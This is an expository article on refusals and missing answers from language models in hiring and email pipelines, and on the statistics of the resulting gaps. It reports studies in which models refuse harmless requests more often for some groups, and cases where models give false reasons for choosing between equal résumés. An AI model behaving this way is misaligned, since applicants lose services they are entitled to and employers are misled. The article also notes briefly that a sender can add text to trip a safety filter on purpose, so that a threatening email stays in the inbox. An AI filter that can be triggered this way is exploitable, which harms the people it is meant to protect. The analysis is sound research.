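A filter that keeps résumés for which the model answered "yes" fails closed, because it drops any résumé with no answer. The same filter can fail open when used to catch threats. Google Cloud lists identifying suspicious emails as a use of AI.IF. If a company quarantines every email for which the answer is "yes", an email with a NULL answer stays in the inbox. This could be a serious weakness, because emails that contain malicious code or threats seem more likely than most to set off a safety filter, and a sender can add text to set it off deliberately.

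The wording of the query also matters. Instead of quarantining the suspicious emails, the company could deliver only those that are not suspicious. These sound equivalent, and they are as long as every email gets an answer. When one does not, the result depends on whether the function returns NULL or false. In SQL the opposite of NULL is still NULL, while the opposite of false is true:

| Query | If a refusal becomes NULL | If a refusal becomes false |
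|---|---|---|
| Keep résumés that fit the job | Applicant left out | Applicant left out |
| Quarantine emails that are suspicious | Email stays in the inbox | Email stays in the inbox |
| Deliver emails that are not suspicious | Email held back | Email delivered |

Neither failing open nor failing closed is safer in general. Failing closed in hiring saves the recruiter time but disadvantages the applicant, who has no way of knowing it happened. Failing open would send every unscored résumé to a recruiter, which adds little work if there are five but a great deal if a provider's outage leaves 5,000. A default that nobody chose is hard to defend, and in the examples above the default follows from a product's sorting rule or from where a programmer put the word "not".

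### Losses over several stages

A pipeline with several stages can lose cases at each one. Suppose a hiring system uses four models. The first summarises the résumé, the second checks the minimum requirements, the third gives a score, and the fourth reviews every applicant's summary. The software drops any applicant who is missing an answer from any of the four. If each stage loses 1% of cases and the losses are independent, 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of applicants remain. If each stage loses 4%, 0.96⁴ = 84.9% remain. In the second case the system drops about 151 of 1,000 applicants, although a report on any one stage would show 96% coverage.

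Whether the multiplication is right depends on how the employer measured the 4%. If each stage loses 4% of the résumés that reach it, 84.9% get through, whatever caused the gaps. But engineers often test each stage separately on the same set of résumés. Multiplying those rates is then right if gaps at different stages are unrelated. If they are related, the share that gets through could be anywhere from 84%, if no résumé fails more than one stage, to 96%, if the same résumés fail every time.

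Gaps often overlap. All four stages may use the same model, so a mention of firearms that triggers a refusal in the first can trigger another in the third. A provider's outage can affect several stages at once. A gap at one stage can also cause a gap at the next. If the summary is NULL and the software joins it to the scoring instructions with an SQL operator, the whole prompt becomes NULL. Snowflake advises customers to make sure the columns they send to AI_FILTER contain no NULLs.

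When the stages tend to fail on the same résumés, fewer applicants are lost in total, but the losses are concentrated on fewer people. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 résumés mention firearms, and that in separate tests each stage fails on 31% of those and on 1% of the other 900. Each stage then loses 40 résumés in 1,000, the same 4% as before. If failures are independent within each group, about 887 applicants get through all four stages, compared with 849 if every résumé had the same 4% risk at each stage. Those who get through include about 865 of the 900 applicants who did not mention firearms, but only about 23 of the 100 who did.

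## Which people and cases go unanswered

In the hypothetical four-stage example, models fail far more often on résumés that mention firearms. Researchers have looked for similar disparities in real models, usually by sending the same request many times and changing only the person it describes or the person who sends it. They have found them in several models, but the groups that get fewer answers vary with the model and the task. None of the studies below counted refusals in a working hiring system, so they show that some groups can get fewer answers but not how many applicants this affects.

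### Early findings

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, asked Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, to complete harmless sentences such as "Mohammed got into the plane to". Their 1,792 prompts used names associated with White Americans and ten other groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and women. They ran each prompt three times on each of three sizes of the model and sorted the replies by hand. The table shows how often the model refused:

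| Size of Llama 2 | Muslim names | White American names |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 2% |
| 13 billion | 29% | 4% |
| 70 billion | 50% | 32% |

These figures include refusals with prejudiced explanations. The smallest model completed the sentence about John by having him fly to Hawaii, but refused to complete the one about Mohammed on the grounds that it would not refer to violence, which the sentence does not mention.

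The researchers built their templates from stereotypes about each group, so the refusal rates are probably much higher than ordinary text would produce. Rates also varied by name within a group, with Mohammed and Fatima drawing more refusals than Jafar and Shaheen, so a group average can hide large differences between people.

The gap can also reverse. According to *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Llama 2 refused most prompts that mentioned White identities and comparatively few that mentioned Black women. Perhaps the word "White" makes a prompt look like the start of a racist request more than the name John does.

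Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, varied the person asking. They put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. The table gives the share of questions that each model refused:

| Model | No biography | American, less educated | Foreign, highly educated | Foreign, less educated |
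|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | 3.01% | 3.77% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.55% | 0.60% | 1.83% |

Claude's refusal rate rose only for users who were both foreign and less educated, so a test that averaged over either trait would have understated the increase. In one case, Claude refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases most of its energy as heat, but it answered the same question when the prompt included no user biography.

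Many of the biographies were close to caricature, with broken English and a fondness for fishing, which may have exaggerated the effect. They also described the user, whereas in hiring the user is a recruiter and the text describes someone else, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

These models are all outdated, but some of the patterns lasted into the next generation. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) reports that Llama 3 refused less often than Llama 2 when given personas of different religions, but still refused most often for Jewish (7.7%) and Muslim (7.4%) personas.

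### Requests for harmful content

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) make the broadest comparison of groups. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a blog post arguing that some group does not deserve good schools, and inserted each of 41 groups into every template. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested Gemini twice, once with its safety filter off and once with the filter set to block only content it rated as very likely to be unsafe.

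Refusal patterns differed between groups in 15 of the 16 combinations of model setting and attribute. The exception was gender in GPT-4o. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent:

| Attribute | Refused most | Refused least |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists |
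| Sexual orientation | Varies by model | Heterosexual people |

When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two groups with high refusal rates, as in "Mexican transgender men", the combined group's rate usually fell between the two separate rates. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate sharply.

The researchers ran each prompt only once. A keyword search caught most of the refusals, and then each model sorted its own replies. Human readers found that this worked well for full refusals but badly for telling partial refusals from compliance.

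Refusing is the right response to the requests for insults in this task, so a high refusal rate protects the group, whereas refusing an employer's request to score an applicant withholds a service from that applicant. Both kinds of refusal could occur because mentioning a group makes a model more likely to refuse any request. But a model that refuses to insult Mexicans may still score a Mexican applicant's résumé, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it would.

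### Harmless requests

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts. On a test set built around statements about minorities, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. The older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

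The gap depends heavily on the material. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 0.53% of prompts in another set, which was taken from Wikipedia sentences about people and groups.

Raw refusal rates can also suggest a bias that the model does not have. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts and 60% of toxic ones, whichever group they mention. If half the prompts about one group are toxic, and a tenth of those about another, the model refuses 31% of the first set and 7.8% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

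Adjusted rate for a group = Σ (refusal rate for that group within each type of prompt × that type's share of the whole test)

If 30% of the whole test is toxic, both groups in the example get an adjusted rate of 19.4%, and the apparent bias disappears. In the study, the correction changed the rates by at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. An employer that compares refusal rates for men and women needs a similar correction if a larger share of the men than of the women apply for guard jobs.

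In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when users introduced themselves as Black than when they introduced themselves as White, and 1.8 points less likely when they introduced themselves as Singaporean.

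Most of the responses the study counts as refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Only 38 of 1,743 declined outright, and users who said they were White received more of these than any other group. An evasion also leaves the pipeline without a score, so counting only explicit refusals would miss nearly all of the gap.

### Pictures and missing evidence

The gaps can be much larger with models that read images. *VISTA* (2026) reports refusal rates for six such models by the ethnic group of the person concerned. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The usual reason given in Qwen2-VL's refusals was that nobody should judge people by their appearance, which does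 not explain why it refused more often for Asian people.

In some tasks, the patients who get an answer are worse off. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had to diagnose a patient from a medical image that was not there, although the prompt stated that one image was attached. The only correct response was to decline. The researchers described the patient in 13 ways and measured how closely refusal followed the description, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one:

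| Model | Skin photo | X-ray | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.92 | 0.58 | Always refused |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Gemini | No clear link | 0.20 | No clear link |

For skin photos, whether Claude declined or invented a diagnosis depended almost entirely on how the patient was described. Declining at the same rate for every description would still leave many invented diagnoses unless that rate was close to 100%.

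Models can answer "cannot tell" more often for some groups because those groups are harder to identify from the text. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created versions of the same résumés with names, memberships and other details that suggested different ethnic groups. As a check, they asked four models to identify the group in 504 of these versions. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but in 48% for Native American versions and 8% for White ones. Most of the misses were "cannot tell" answers.

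The White versions listed things like a university alumni network and local volunteering, which people of any group might mention, so declining to guess was reasonable. But if an employer used a model to fill in applicants' ethnicity for a bias audit, most of the White applicants would be missing from the comparison.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Other gaps are deliberate. A pipeline may accept a model's answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and send the remaining cases to a person. Computer scientists call this selective classification. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters.

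Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing costs. Suppose a wrong hiring decision costs £50, a recruiter's review costs £5, and a right decision costs nothing. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer costs £50 × (1 − p) on average. The review is cheaper when this exceeds £5, which happens when p is below 0.9. In general:

Abstain if p < 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error)

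A higher threshold lowers coverage but usually raises conditional accuracy, because models tend to be right more often when they are more confident. If the cost of a review fell to £1, the threshold would rise to 98% and the recruiter would see many more résumés.

The rule requires accurate confidence figures, so that answers with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, and the true cost of abstaining. If the software rejects every applicant for whom the model gives no answer, the £5 figure is wrong, because no recruiter reviews the résumé and the harm falls on the applicant.

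### How abstaining can widen a gap

Jones and colleagues found that a threshold can raise accuracy overall while leaving some groups further behind. The following example shows how. A model decides on 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom belong to a smaller group that it judges badly. The employer then discards every answer that falls below the confidence threshold:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
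|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| Right but unsure | 110 | 25 | 135 |
| Wrong and unsure | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Wrong but confident | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy with no threshold | 90% | 45% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with the threshold | 97.2% | 40% | 93.5% |
| Coverage with the threshold | 80% | 50% | 77% |

The employer sees accuracy rise from 85.5% to 93.5%, but for the smaller group it falls from 45% to 40%, and half the group's members get no answer. The threshold removes uncertain answers, but the model makes most of its mistakes about this group with high confidence.

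Such mistakes can occur when a model relies on a clue that usually works. One of the five datasets that Jones and colleagues used contains chest X-rays, some showing fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but results varied for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. Its accuracy fell in a task about hair colour in photographs. In three tasks, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The fifth task asked whether one sentence follows from another. Abstaining on half the cases there raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew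 from 12 points to 20.

To explain this, the researchers gave each case a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero. Accuracy at a threshold τ is therefore:

Accuracy = share with margin above τ ÷ (share with margin above τ + share with margin below −τ)

Jones and colleagues proved that a higher threshold raises accuracy for groups the model gets right more than half the time and lowers it for groups it gets right less than half the time. The proof covers groups whose margins form a bell curve or one of a wider family of symmetric curves. If a bell curve is centred above zero, the model is right about most of the group, and removing answers with margins near zero takes out proportionally more wrong answers than right ones. If the curve is centred below zero, it takes out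 proportionally more right answers.

They also compared this with a model that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, without regard to group. In the example above, the threshold keeps 720 of 855 right answers and 50 of 145 wrong ones. If every group kept its right and wrong answers at those same rates, the smaller group's accuracy would be about 67%, instead of the 40% it gets with the threshold. On the real datasets, too, the worst group did substantially worse than it would have with random selection.

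Matching the even-handed result is hard when the initial gap is large. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of the worst group and 10% of everyone else. Jones and colleagues' proof implies that, to match that result, the share of cases with almost no confidence must be at least four times as high in the worst group. So a low threshold can make accuracy fair to that group only by leaving a larger share of its members without an answer. This may be a good trade-off if a person reviews those cases, but if the software rejects them, the group gets more accurate answers and fewer interviews.

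Jones and colleagues tested a remedy: reducing the gap between groups before adding a threshold. They trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group had the worst results, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. Abstaining then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets, at close to the even-handed rate, though it fell slightly short of that rate on two. Developers need to know each person's group during training to use this method. An employer that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can measure accuracy and coverage by group before choosing a threshold.

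These experiments used image and text classifiers that predate today's large language models. The arithmetic applies to any system with a confidence threshold, but the size of the effect in a résumé pipeline could be quite different.

### Too few abstentions

Some models, such as Qwen 3 and GPT-4 in the tests above, refuse so rarely that differences in refusal rates between groups hardly matter. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 refused prompts about North Koreans about twice as often as prompts about Americans, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused neither. An employer may therefore be able to avoid most of the problem by choosing a model that rarely refuses.

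Refusing fewer harmless prompts need not make a system less safe. Across the 21 models Al Hasan and Biswas tested, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (−0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones.

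A model that always answers can still be at fault if it sometimes has no basis for an answer. Castleman tested this by giving nine models pairs of résumés for the same job and letting them abstain. In some pairs, one candidate had up to three more relevant qualifications, so a valid screener should have chosen that person. In others, the qualifications were the same and only the wording and signs of race or gender differed, so it should have abstained. The table shows results for software engineering jobs, using anonymised real résumés:

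| Model | Abstained on equal pairs (correct) | Abstained on unequal pairs (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 21% |

Judging a model requires both columns. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also abstained on most pairs that had a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely abstained when there was a right answer, but it picked a winner in nearly a fifth of equal pairs. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 18% of equal pairs of résumés that other models had written for the same kind of job. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

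When models did choose between equal candidates, they sometimes wrote that the qualifications matched and then gave a false reason for preferring one, such as better formatting. Where awards or memberships identified the candidates' race and gender, models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

Castleman argues that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a wrong choice between two résumés can deny a qualified person a job. This is persuasive if a recruiter compares the résumés when the model abstains, but not if the software drops both.

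## Working out why answers are missing

When a model refuses one group of applicants more often than another, the answers are not missing completely at random (MCAR). They may be missing at random (MAR), in which case an analyst can correct a group's average using recorded details, or missing not at random (MNAR), in which case those details are not enough. The type depends on what triggered the refusals and how much of the résumé the analyst uses.

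### Refusals set off by the request

A filter that checks requests runs before the model has produced a score, so it cannot react to the score. It has only the text of the request, meaning the résumé and the employer's instructions. Two requests with identical text have the same chance of a block, whatever score the model would have given. If T is the full text, R is whether the model answered and Y is the score it would have given, then:

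P(R = 1 | T, Y) = P(R = 1 | T)

This is the MAR condition, with the full text as the recorded information. The pipeline should also keep the date and the model version, since a provider can change a filter overnight.

The argument also covers most refusals that the model writes itself, because the model works from the same text. It is weaker for models that reason at length before replying. Such a model might conclude that the soldier is a poor fit for the job and then decline to give a score, so the refusal would depend partly on the score it would have given.

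### From the full text to a few recorded details

Analysts usually adjust for a few columns in a table, such as the job and the years of experience, rather than the full text of a résumé. In the earlier example of a filter that mostly blocked guards with long firearms experience, the missing answers are MAR given the full text, because the filter reacted only to that text, but MNAR given only the job.

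In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked three language models to infer the race of nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is in the state's voter file. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so adjusting for race alone would not have made the voters it labelled representative. The model received only a name and a country code, so the link between age and missing answers must have come through the names. An analyst who had only the voters' race could not have used that link to correct for the gaps.

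### Texts that never get an answer

Adjustment uses answered cases to stand in for similar unanswered ones, so some similar answered cases must exist. Statisticians call this requirement overlap. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, state it for researchers who label some documents by hand and use a model to predict the other labels. They require π(x), the probability that a document with recorded details x is labeled by hand, to stay between a small number η and 1 − η.

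Only the lower limit matters in a scoring pipeline. If the model answers one in four résumés of a certain kind, each answered résumé stands in for four. If it answers one in fifty, each stands in for fifty, and a single odd score can distort the result. If it answers none, there are no scores to use. Suppose a filter blocks every applicant with more than ten years of firearms experience. The analyst could extend the trend in scores from applicants with less experience, but could not check from the recorded scores whether the trend continues.

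Adding more detail makes MAR more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. If an analyst records only the job, there are plenty of comparable guards, but the firearms experience is left out. Using the whole text includes that experience but makes every résumé unique. If the filter also treats the same text the same way every time, each résumé's probability of an answer is either 0 or 1, so MAR holds but doesn't help. The analyst needs a short list of details that captures what the filter reacts to, and some answered résumés for each combination of those details.

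### Filters that check the reply

Other filters check what the model has written. Suppose the employer asks for a score with reasons, and a filter blocks replies that describe a person as dangerous. Low scores are more likely to come with such a description, so the filter removes a larger share of low scores than of high ones.

This can happen even with a single résumé, because a model's scores vary from call to call. Suppose five calls about the soldier would give 35, 62, 58, 40 and 66, an average of 52.2. If the filter blocks the two replies with the lowest scores, the average of the rest is 62. The text was identical in all five calls, so adjusting for the text cannot correct the error. Whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, so the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

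If the model always gave the same reply to the same text, the text would determine the score, and MAR given the full text would hold even with this kind of filter. But the filter would then block that résumé on every call, so there would be no overlap.

The provider's signals often show whether a filter blocked the request or the reply. An employer that stores both as "safety block" loses the easiest clue to whether the answers could be missing at random (MAR).

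### Comparing refusal rates

The easiest check is to compare the share of missing answers between groups of applicants, using whatever the employer has recorded about them. Suppose 65 of 500 guard applicants (13%) and 25 of 500 warehouse applicants (5%) have no score. The difference is about four and a half times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the scores are not missing completely at random (MCAR). With only 50 applicants for each job, a similar difference could easily arise by chance.

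In the voter study, Haiku gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters, compared with 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. In a sample with equal numbers of the four groups, three-quarters of the unlabelled voters would be Black or White. A missing label is therefore evidence about the voter's race, so the gaps are not MCAR.

A difference in refusal rates can suggest a cause but doesn't prove it. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful messages in civil language. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the messages in one dataset and 32.5% in another, which contains many more names of social groups. Those names are a plausible cause, but the datasets may differ in other ways.

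Equal rates of missing answers do not prove that the answers are missing completely at random (MCAR), because the filter may depend on something nobody recorded. Different causes can also offset each other. Haiku's "Unknown" answers were more common for older Black voters, but its refusals were more common for younger ones, so a comparison that pooled the two would have understated both patterns.

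### Modelling the gaps

The next step is to predict R from several details at once. In this example, the employer has also recorded whether each résumé mentions firearms:

| Missing scores | Mentions firearms | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 63 of 300 (21%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Warehouse applicants | 21 of 100 (21%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |

The totals are still 65 and 25, but the job no longer makes any difference. Guards are missing more often only because more of them mention firearms. With many details, a table like this becomes unwieldy, and analysts usually fit a logistic regression. If p is the probability of a gap:

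log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × guard + b₂ × firearms

Here b₁ is zero and b₂ is about 3.3, so mentioning firearms multiplies the odds of a gap by about 26. The employer should therefore adjust for mentions of firearms rather than for the job.

If the same model predicts a missing answer with near certainty for some kinds of résumé, there is a lack of overlap, meaning that few or no similar résumés received answers. An employer can also train a classifier on the full text to look for phrases that nobody thought to record, but should test it on résumés left out of the training.

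None of this can prove that the gaps are MAR. A model of R shows which recorded details predict the gaps, but it cannot show whether the missing scores resemble the recorded ones after the analyst adjusts for those details.

### Repeating the call

Sending the same request again distinguishes temporary faults from consistent refusals. A timeout probably won't recur, but a filter triggered by the word "firearms" will probably block the request again. Pipal and colleagues sent 200 names a second time with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's replies, set to zero. Haiku gave the same result for every name, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99.5% of them. A bad connection is very unlikely to cause gaps this consistent.

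Other models are less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions on potentially harmful requests flipped between runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three is too few to estimate how often a model refuses a particular résumé, since a model that refuses it one time in five would answer all three times about half the time.

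If a résumé gets through on some calls, the employer can use that applicant's own score, which is better than using a similar applicant's. But the score is trustworthy only if the request triggered the block. If a filter was checking the replies, the scores that got through may be unusual, as in the example of the soldier's five calls. If a résumé never gets through, the employer has found a case without overlap.

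### Changing one detail at a time

To find out what causes a gap, the employer can change only one part of the request. It could delete the line about firearms from résumés that the model refused, and add the same line to résumés that it scored. If refusals fall in the first set and rise in the second, the line is a cause. Many of the studies that compared names or groups used this method.

Pipal and colleagues varied how much Haiku was told about each voter:

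| Information in the request | Share of voters labelled |
|---|---|
| Full name | 53.8% |
| Surname only | 28.8% |
| First name only | 9.9% |
| Full name and county | 31.1% |

Removing part of the name lowered coverage, as expected if the model abstains when it has too little information. Adding the county also lowered coverage, although the county makes race easier to infer. Pipal and colleagues observe that Haiku refuses more often when a request looks like a query about an identifiable person. So answers are missing for at least two reasons, and giving the model more information can reduce one problem while making the other worse.

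The prompt's wording also affects how often a model answers. In a test on 200 voters, Haiku labelled 50% with the standard wording and 82% when the prompt explained that the results were for research and would be combined. It labelled only 1% when the prompt asked for "ethnic or cultural background". Gaps therefore depend on the whole request, and an employer may be able to remove some of them by editing its prompt.

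The research wording produced more labels, but accuracy among the labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. If the original labels stayed as accurate as before, only about three in ten of the additional labels were right. This suggests that many of the original abstentions happened because the names were hard to classify.

The same method can help identify a filter that checks replies. The employer can ask for just a number instead of a number with reasons. If the blocked résumés then receive scores, the filter was probably reacting to the reasons. These experiments test only the causes that somebody thinks of. They also reveal more about why a score is missing than about what it would have been, because an edited résumé may get a different score from the original.

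### Getting answers for a random sample of gaps

To learn whether the missing scores differ from the recorded ones, the employer has to obtain some of the missing scores. It could ask recruiters to score 30 of the 65 unscored guards, chosen at random. The recruiters should also score 30 randomly chosen guards whom the model did score, without knowing which guards the model scored. If they scored only the first group, a recruiter who marks more generously than the model would make the unscored guards look better than they are.

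If the recruiters give the unscored guards 15 points more on average than the scored ones, the job alone does not explain why scores are missing. The employer can then compare scored and unscored guards who all mention firearms. If the difference disappears, the missing scores may be MAR given whether a guard mentions firearms. If it remains, the missing scores depend either on something the employer has not recorded or on the score itself.

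The employer has to randomly choose which résumés to label. Dell and Rambachan point out that random selection guarantees that the labels are missing at random (MAR), because a random draw cannot depend on the answer. This guarantee no longer holds if recruiters skip the difficult résumés, or if the employer uses a second model that refuses some of the same résumés as the first.

Small samples detect only large differences. If scores typically vary by about 10 points around the average, two groups of 30 will not reliably reveal a difference of less than about 7 points. This check also shows only whether recruiters rate the unscored applicants differently, not whether the model would have.

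### Why the recorded scores cannot settle the question

Without further assumptions, an employer cannot use the data it already has to tell whether answers are missing at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR). Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any MNAR model an analyst fits, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well.

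The proof splits the fitted model into two parts:

f(recorded values, gaps) × f(missing values | recorded values, gaps)

The first part describes the recorded scores and the pattern of gaps, and the second describes the missing scores, so the analyst can check only the first against the data. Molenberghs and colleagues keep the first part and replace the second with f(missing values | recorded values), which is what MAR implies. The new model makes different predictions about the missing scores but the same predictions about everything recorded.

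In the earlier example, 300 guards had scores, which averaged 64, and 200 had none. An analyst who assumes that the missing scores also average 64 gets an average of 64 for all 500 guards, while one who assumes that they average 79 gets 70. Both assumptions are consistent with the 300 scores and 200 blanks.

Some statistical tests are meant to distinguish MAR from MNAR, but they rely on an assumption about the missing values. For example, an analyst might assume that the guards' full set of scores would form a bell curve. If the recorded scores form a bell curve with the top cut off, the test will indicate that high scores are missing. But if the full set is actually lopsided, the recorded scores could have that shape without any high scores missing.

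Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken a month before Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote, since staying away would count as a "no". Many answered "don't know". An analysis that assumed MAR put the "yes" share at 89.2%, and one that assumed MNAR put it at 78.2%. The actual share was 88.5%.

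Nine further models gave estimates between 74.1% and 89.2%. Four of them reproduced the recorded answers perfectly, though at least two of these filled in the missing answers very differently. When Molenberghs and colleagues converted those four into their MAR counterparts, each gave 89.2%. They take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. But only the vote showed which estimate was close, and a missing answer from someone undecided about independence has little in common with one caused by a safety filter blocking a résumé.

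The proof covers only data the analyst already has. Obtaining scores for a random sample of the missing answers can reveal more because it adds new data.

### Two studies that assumed MCAR

Two studies mentioned earlier classed models' gaps as MCAR, and both can be tested against this argument. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, models invented questionnaire answers for imaginary students in batches of ten. Four of the five models tended to stop partway through one student's questionnaire, return nothing for the rest of the batch, and then start the next batch normally. Of Gemini's 882 students, none lacked an answer to the first question, but 143 lacked an answer to the last. Only about 8% of Gemini's individual answers were missing, so the 14% to 35% reported as missing appears to be the share of students with at least one gap.

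Refusals played no apparent part in this, and the study argues that a question's position is unrelated to the answer. Strictly, the gaps are MAR given the position, because later questions have more. For any single question, treating them as MCAR is reasonable if the students who were cut off would have answered like the others. That assumption is less certain for Llama, which had 127 gaps on the first question and 272 on the last. The study describes Llama's gaps as random but leaves their cause to future research.

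The "missing completely at random" (MCAR) label is harder to defend in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, which estimates models' abilities from the test questions they get right. Its appendix justifies the label by calling safety refusals "external" failures, but a cause outside the model can still depend on the question, in which case the answers are not missing completely at random.

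The same appendix also gives safety mechanisms as an example of MNAR. Its simulation hides every wrong answer to a randomly chosen set of questions. A filter that reacted to the question would hide right answers too, so the simulation better describes a model that declines when it would have been wrong. If the question triggers the refusal, the gaps could be MAR, because the analysis includes the question and model for each gap, and other models may have answered the same question.

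The paper's method ranked models well in all three simulations, so the label may matter little for ranking models. It would matter to an employer, because when answers are missing completely at random (MCAR), the scored applicants are a fair sample of everyone who applied.

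## How dropping unanswered cases biases a result

If the scored applicants are not a fair sample of everyone who applied, their average score will usually differ from the average for all applicants. Software often computes the average over scored applicants by default, as SQL does when it skips NULLs. Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with people who do not answer, and have a short formula for the size of the error.

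### The formula

Suppose an employer wants to know what share of its applicants are qualified. It asks a model to mark each applicant 1 if qualified or 0 if not, and averages the marks it receives. Let y be an applicant's mark and p the chance the model answers. For now, assume every mark the model gives is right.

Over many runs, an applicant with a 90% chance of an answer is in the answered group nine times in ten, so each case counts in proportion to its p:

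Mean of answered cases ≈ mean(p × y) ÷ mean(p)

Subtracting the mean of all cases gives the bias:

Bias ≈ mean(p × y) ÷ mean(p) − mean(y)

Putting both terms over mean(p) turns this into:

Bias ≈ (mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)) ÷ mean(p) = Cov(p, y) ÷ mean(p)

The part in brackets is the covariance of p and y. It is positive if cases with a high y tend to be more likely to get an answer, negative if they tend to be less likely to, and zero if p and y have no linear relationship. The formula is approximate because the number of answers varies a little by chance, but this hardly matters with hundreds of cases.

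Here is an example with 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified:

| | Qualified (y = 1) | Unqualified (y = 0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Expected answers | 450 | 300 | 750 |

Of the 750 applicants with an answer, 450 are qualified, so the employer reports a rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. The formula gives the same 10-point bias. The mean of p × y is 0.45, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.075, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.10.

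Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the covariance as a product of three quantities:

Bias ≈ correlation of p and y × spread of p × spread of y ÷ mean(p)

"Spread" here means the standard deviation. In the example, the bias is 1 × 0.15 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, which is again 0.10. The bias disappears if the chance of an answer is unrelated to what the employer is measuring. It also disappears if everyone has the same chance, however low, because missing answers then only shrink the sample. If the other quantities stay the same, lower coverage increases the bias.

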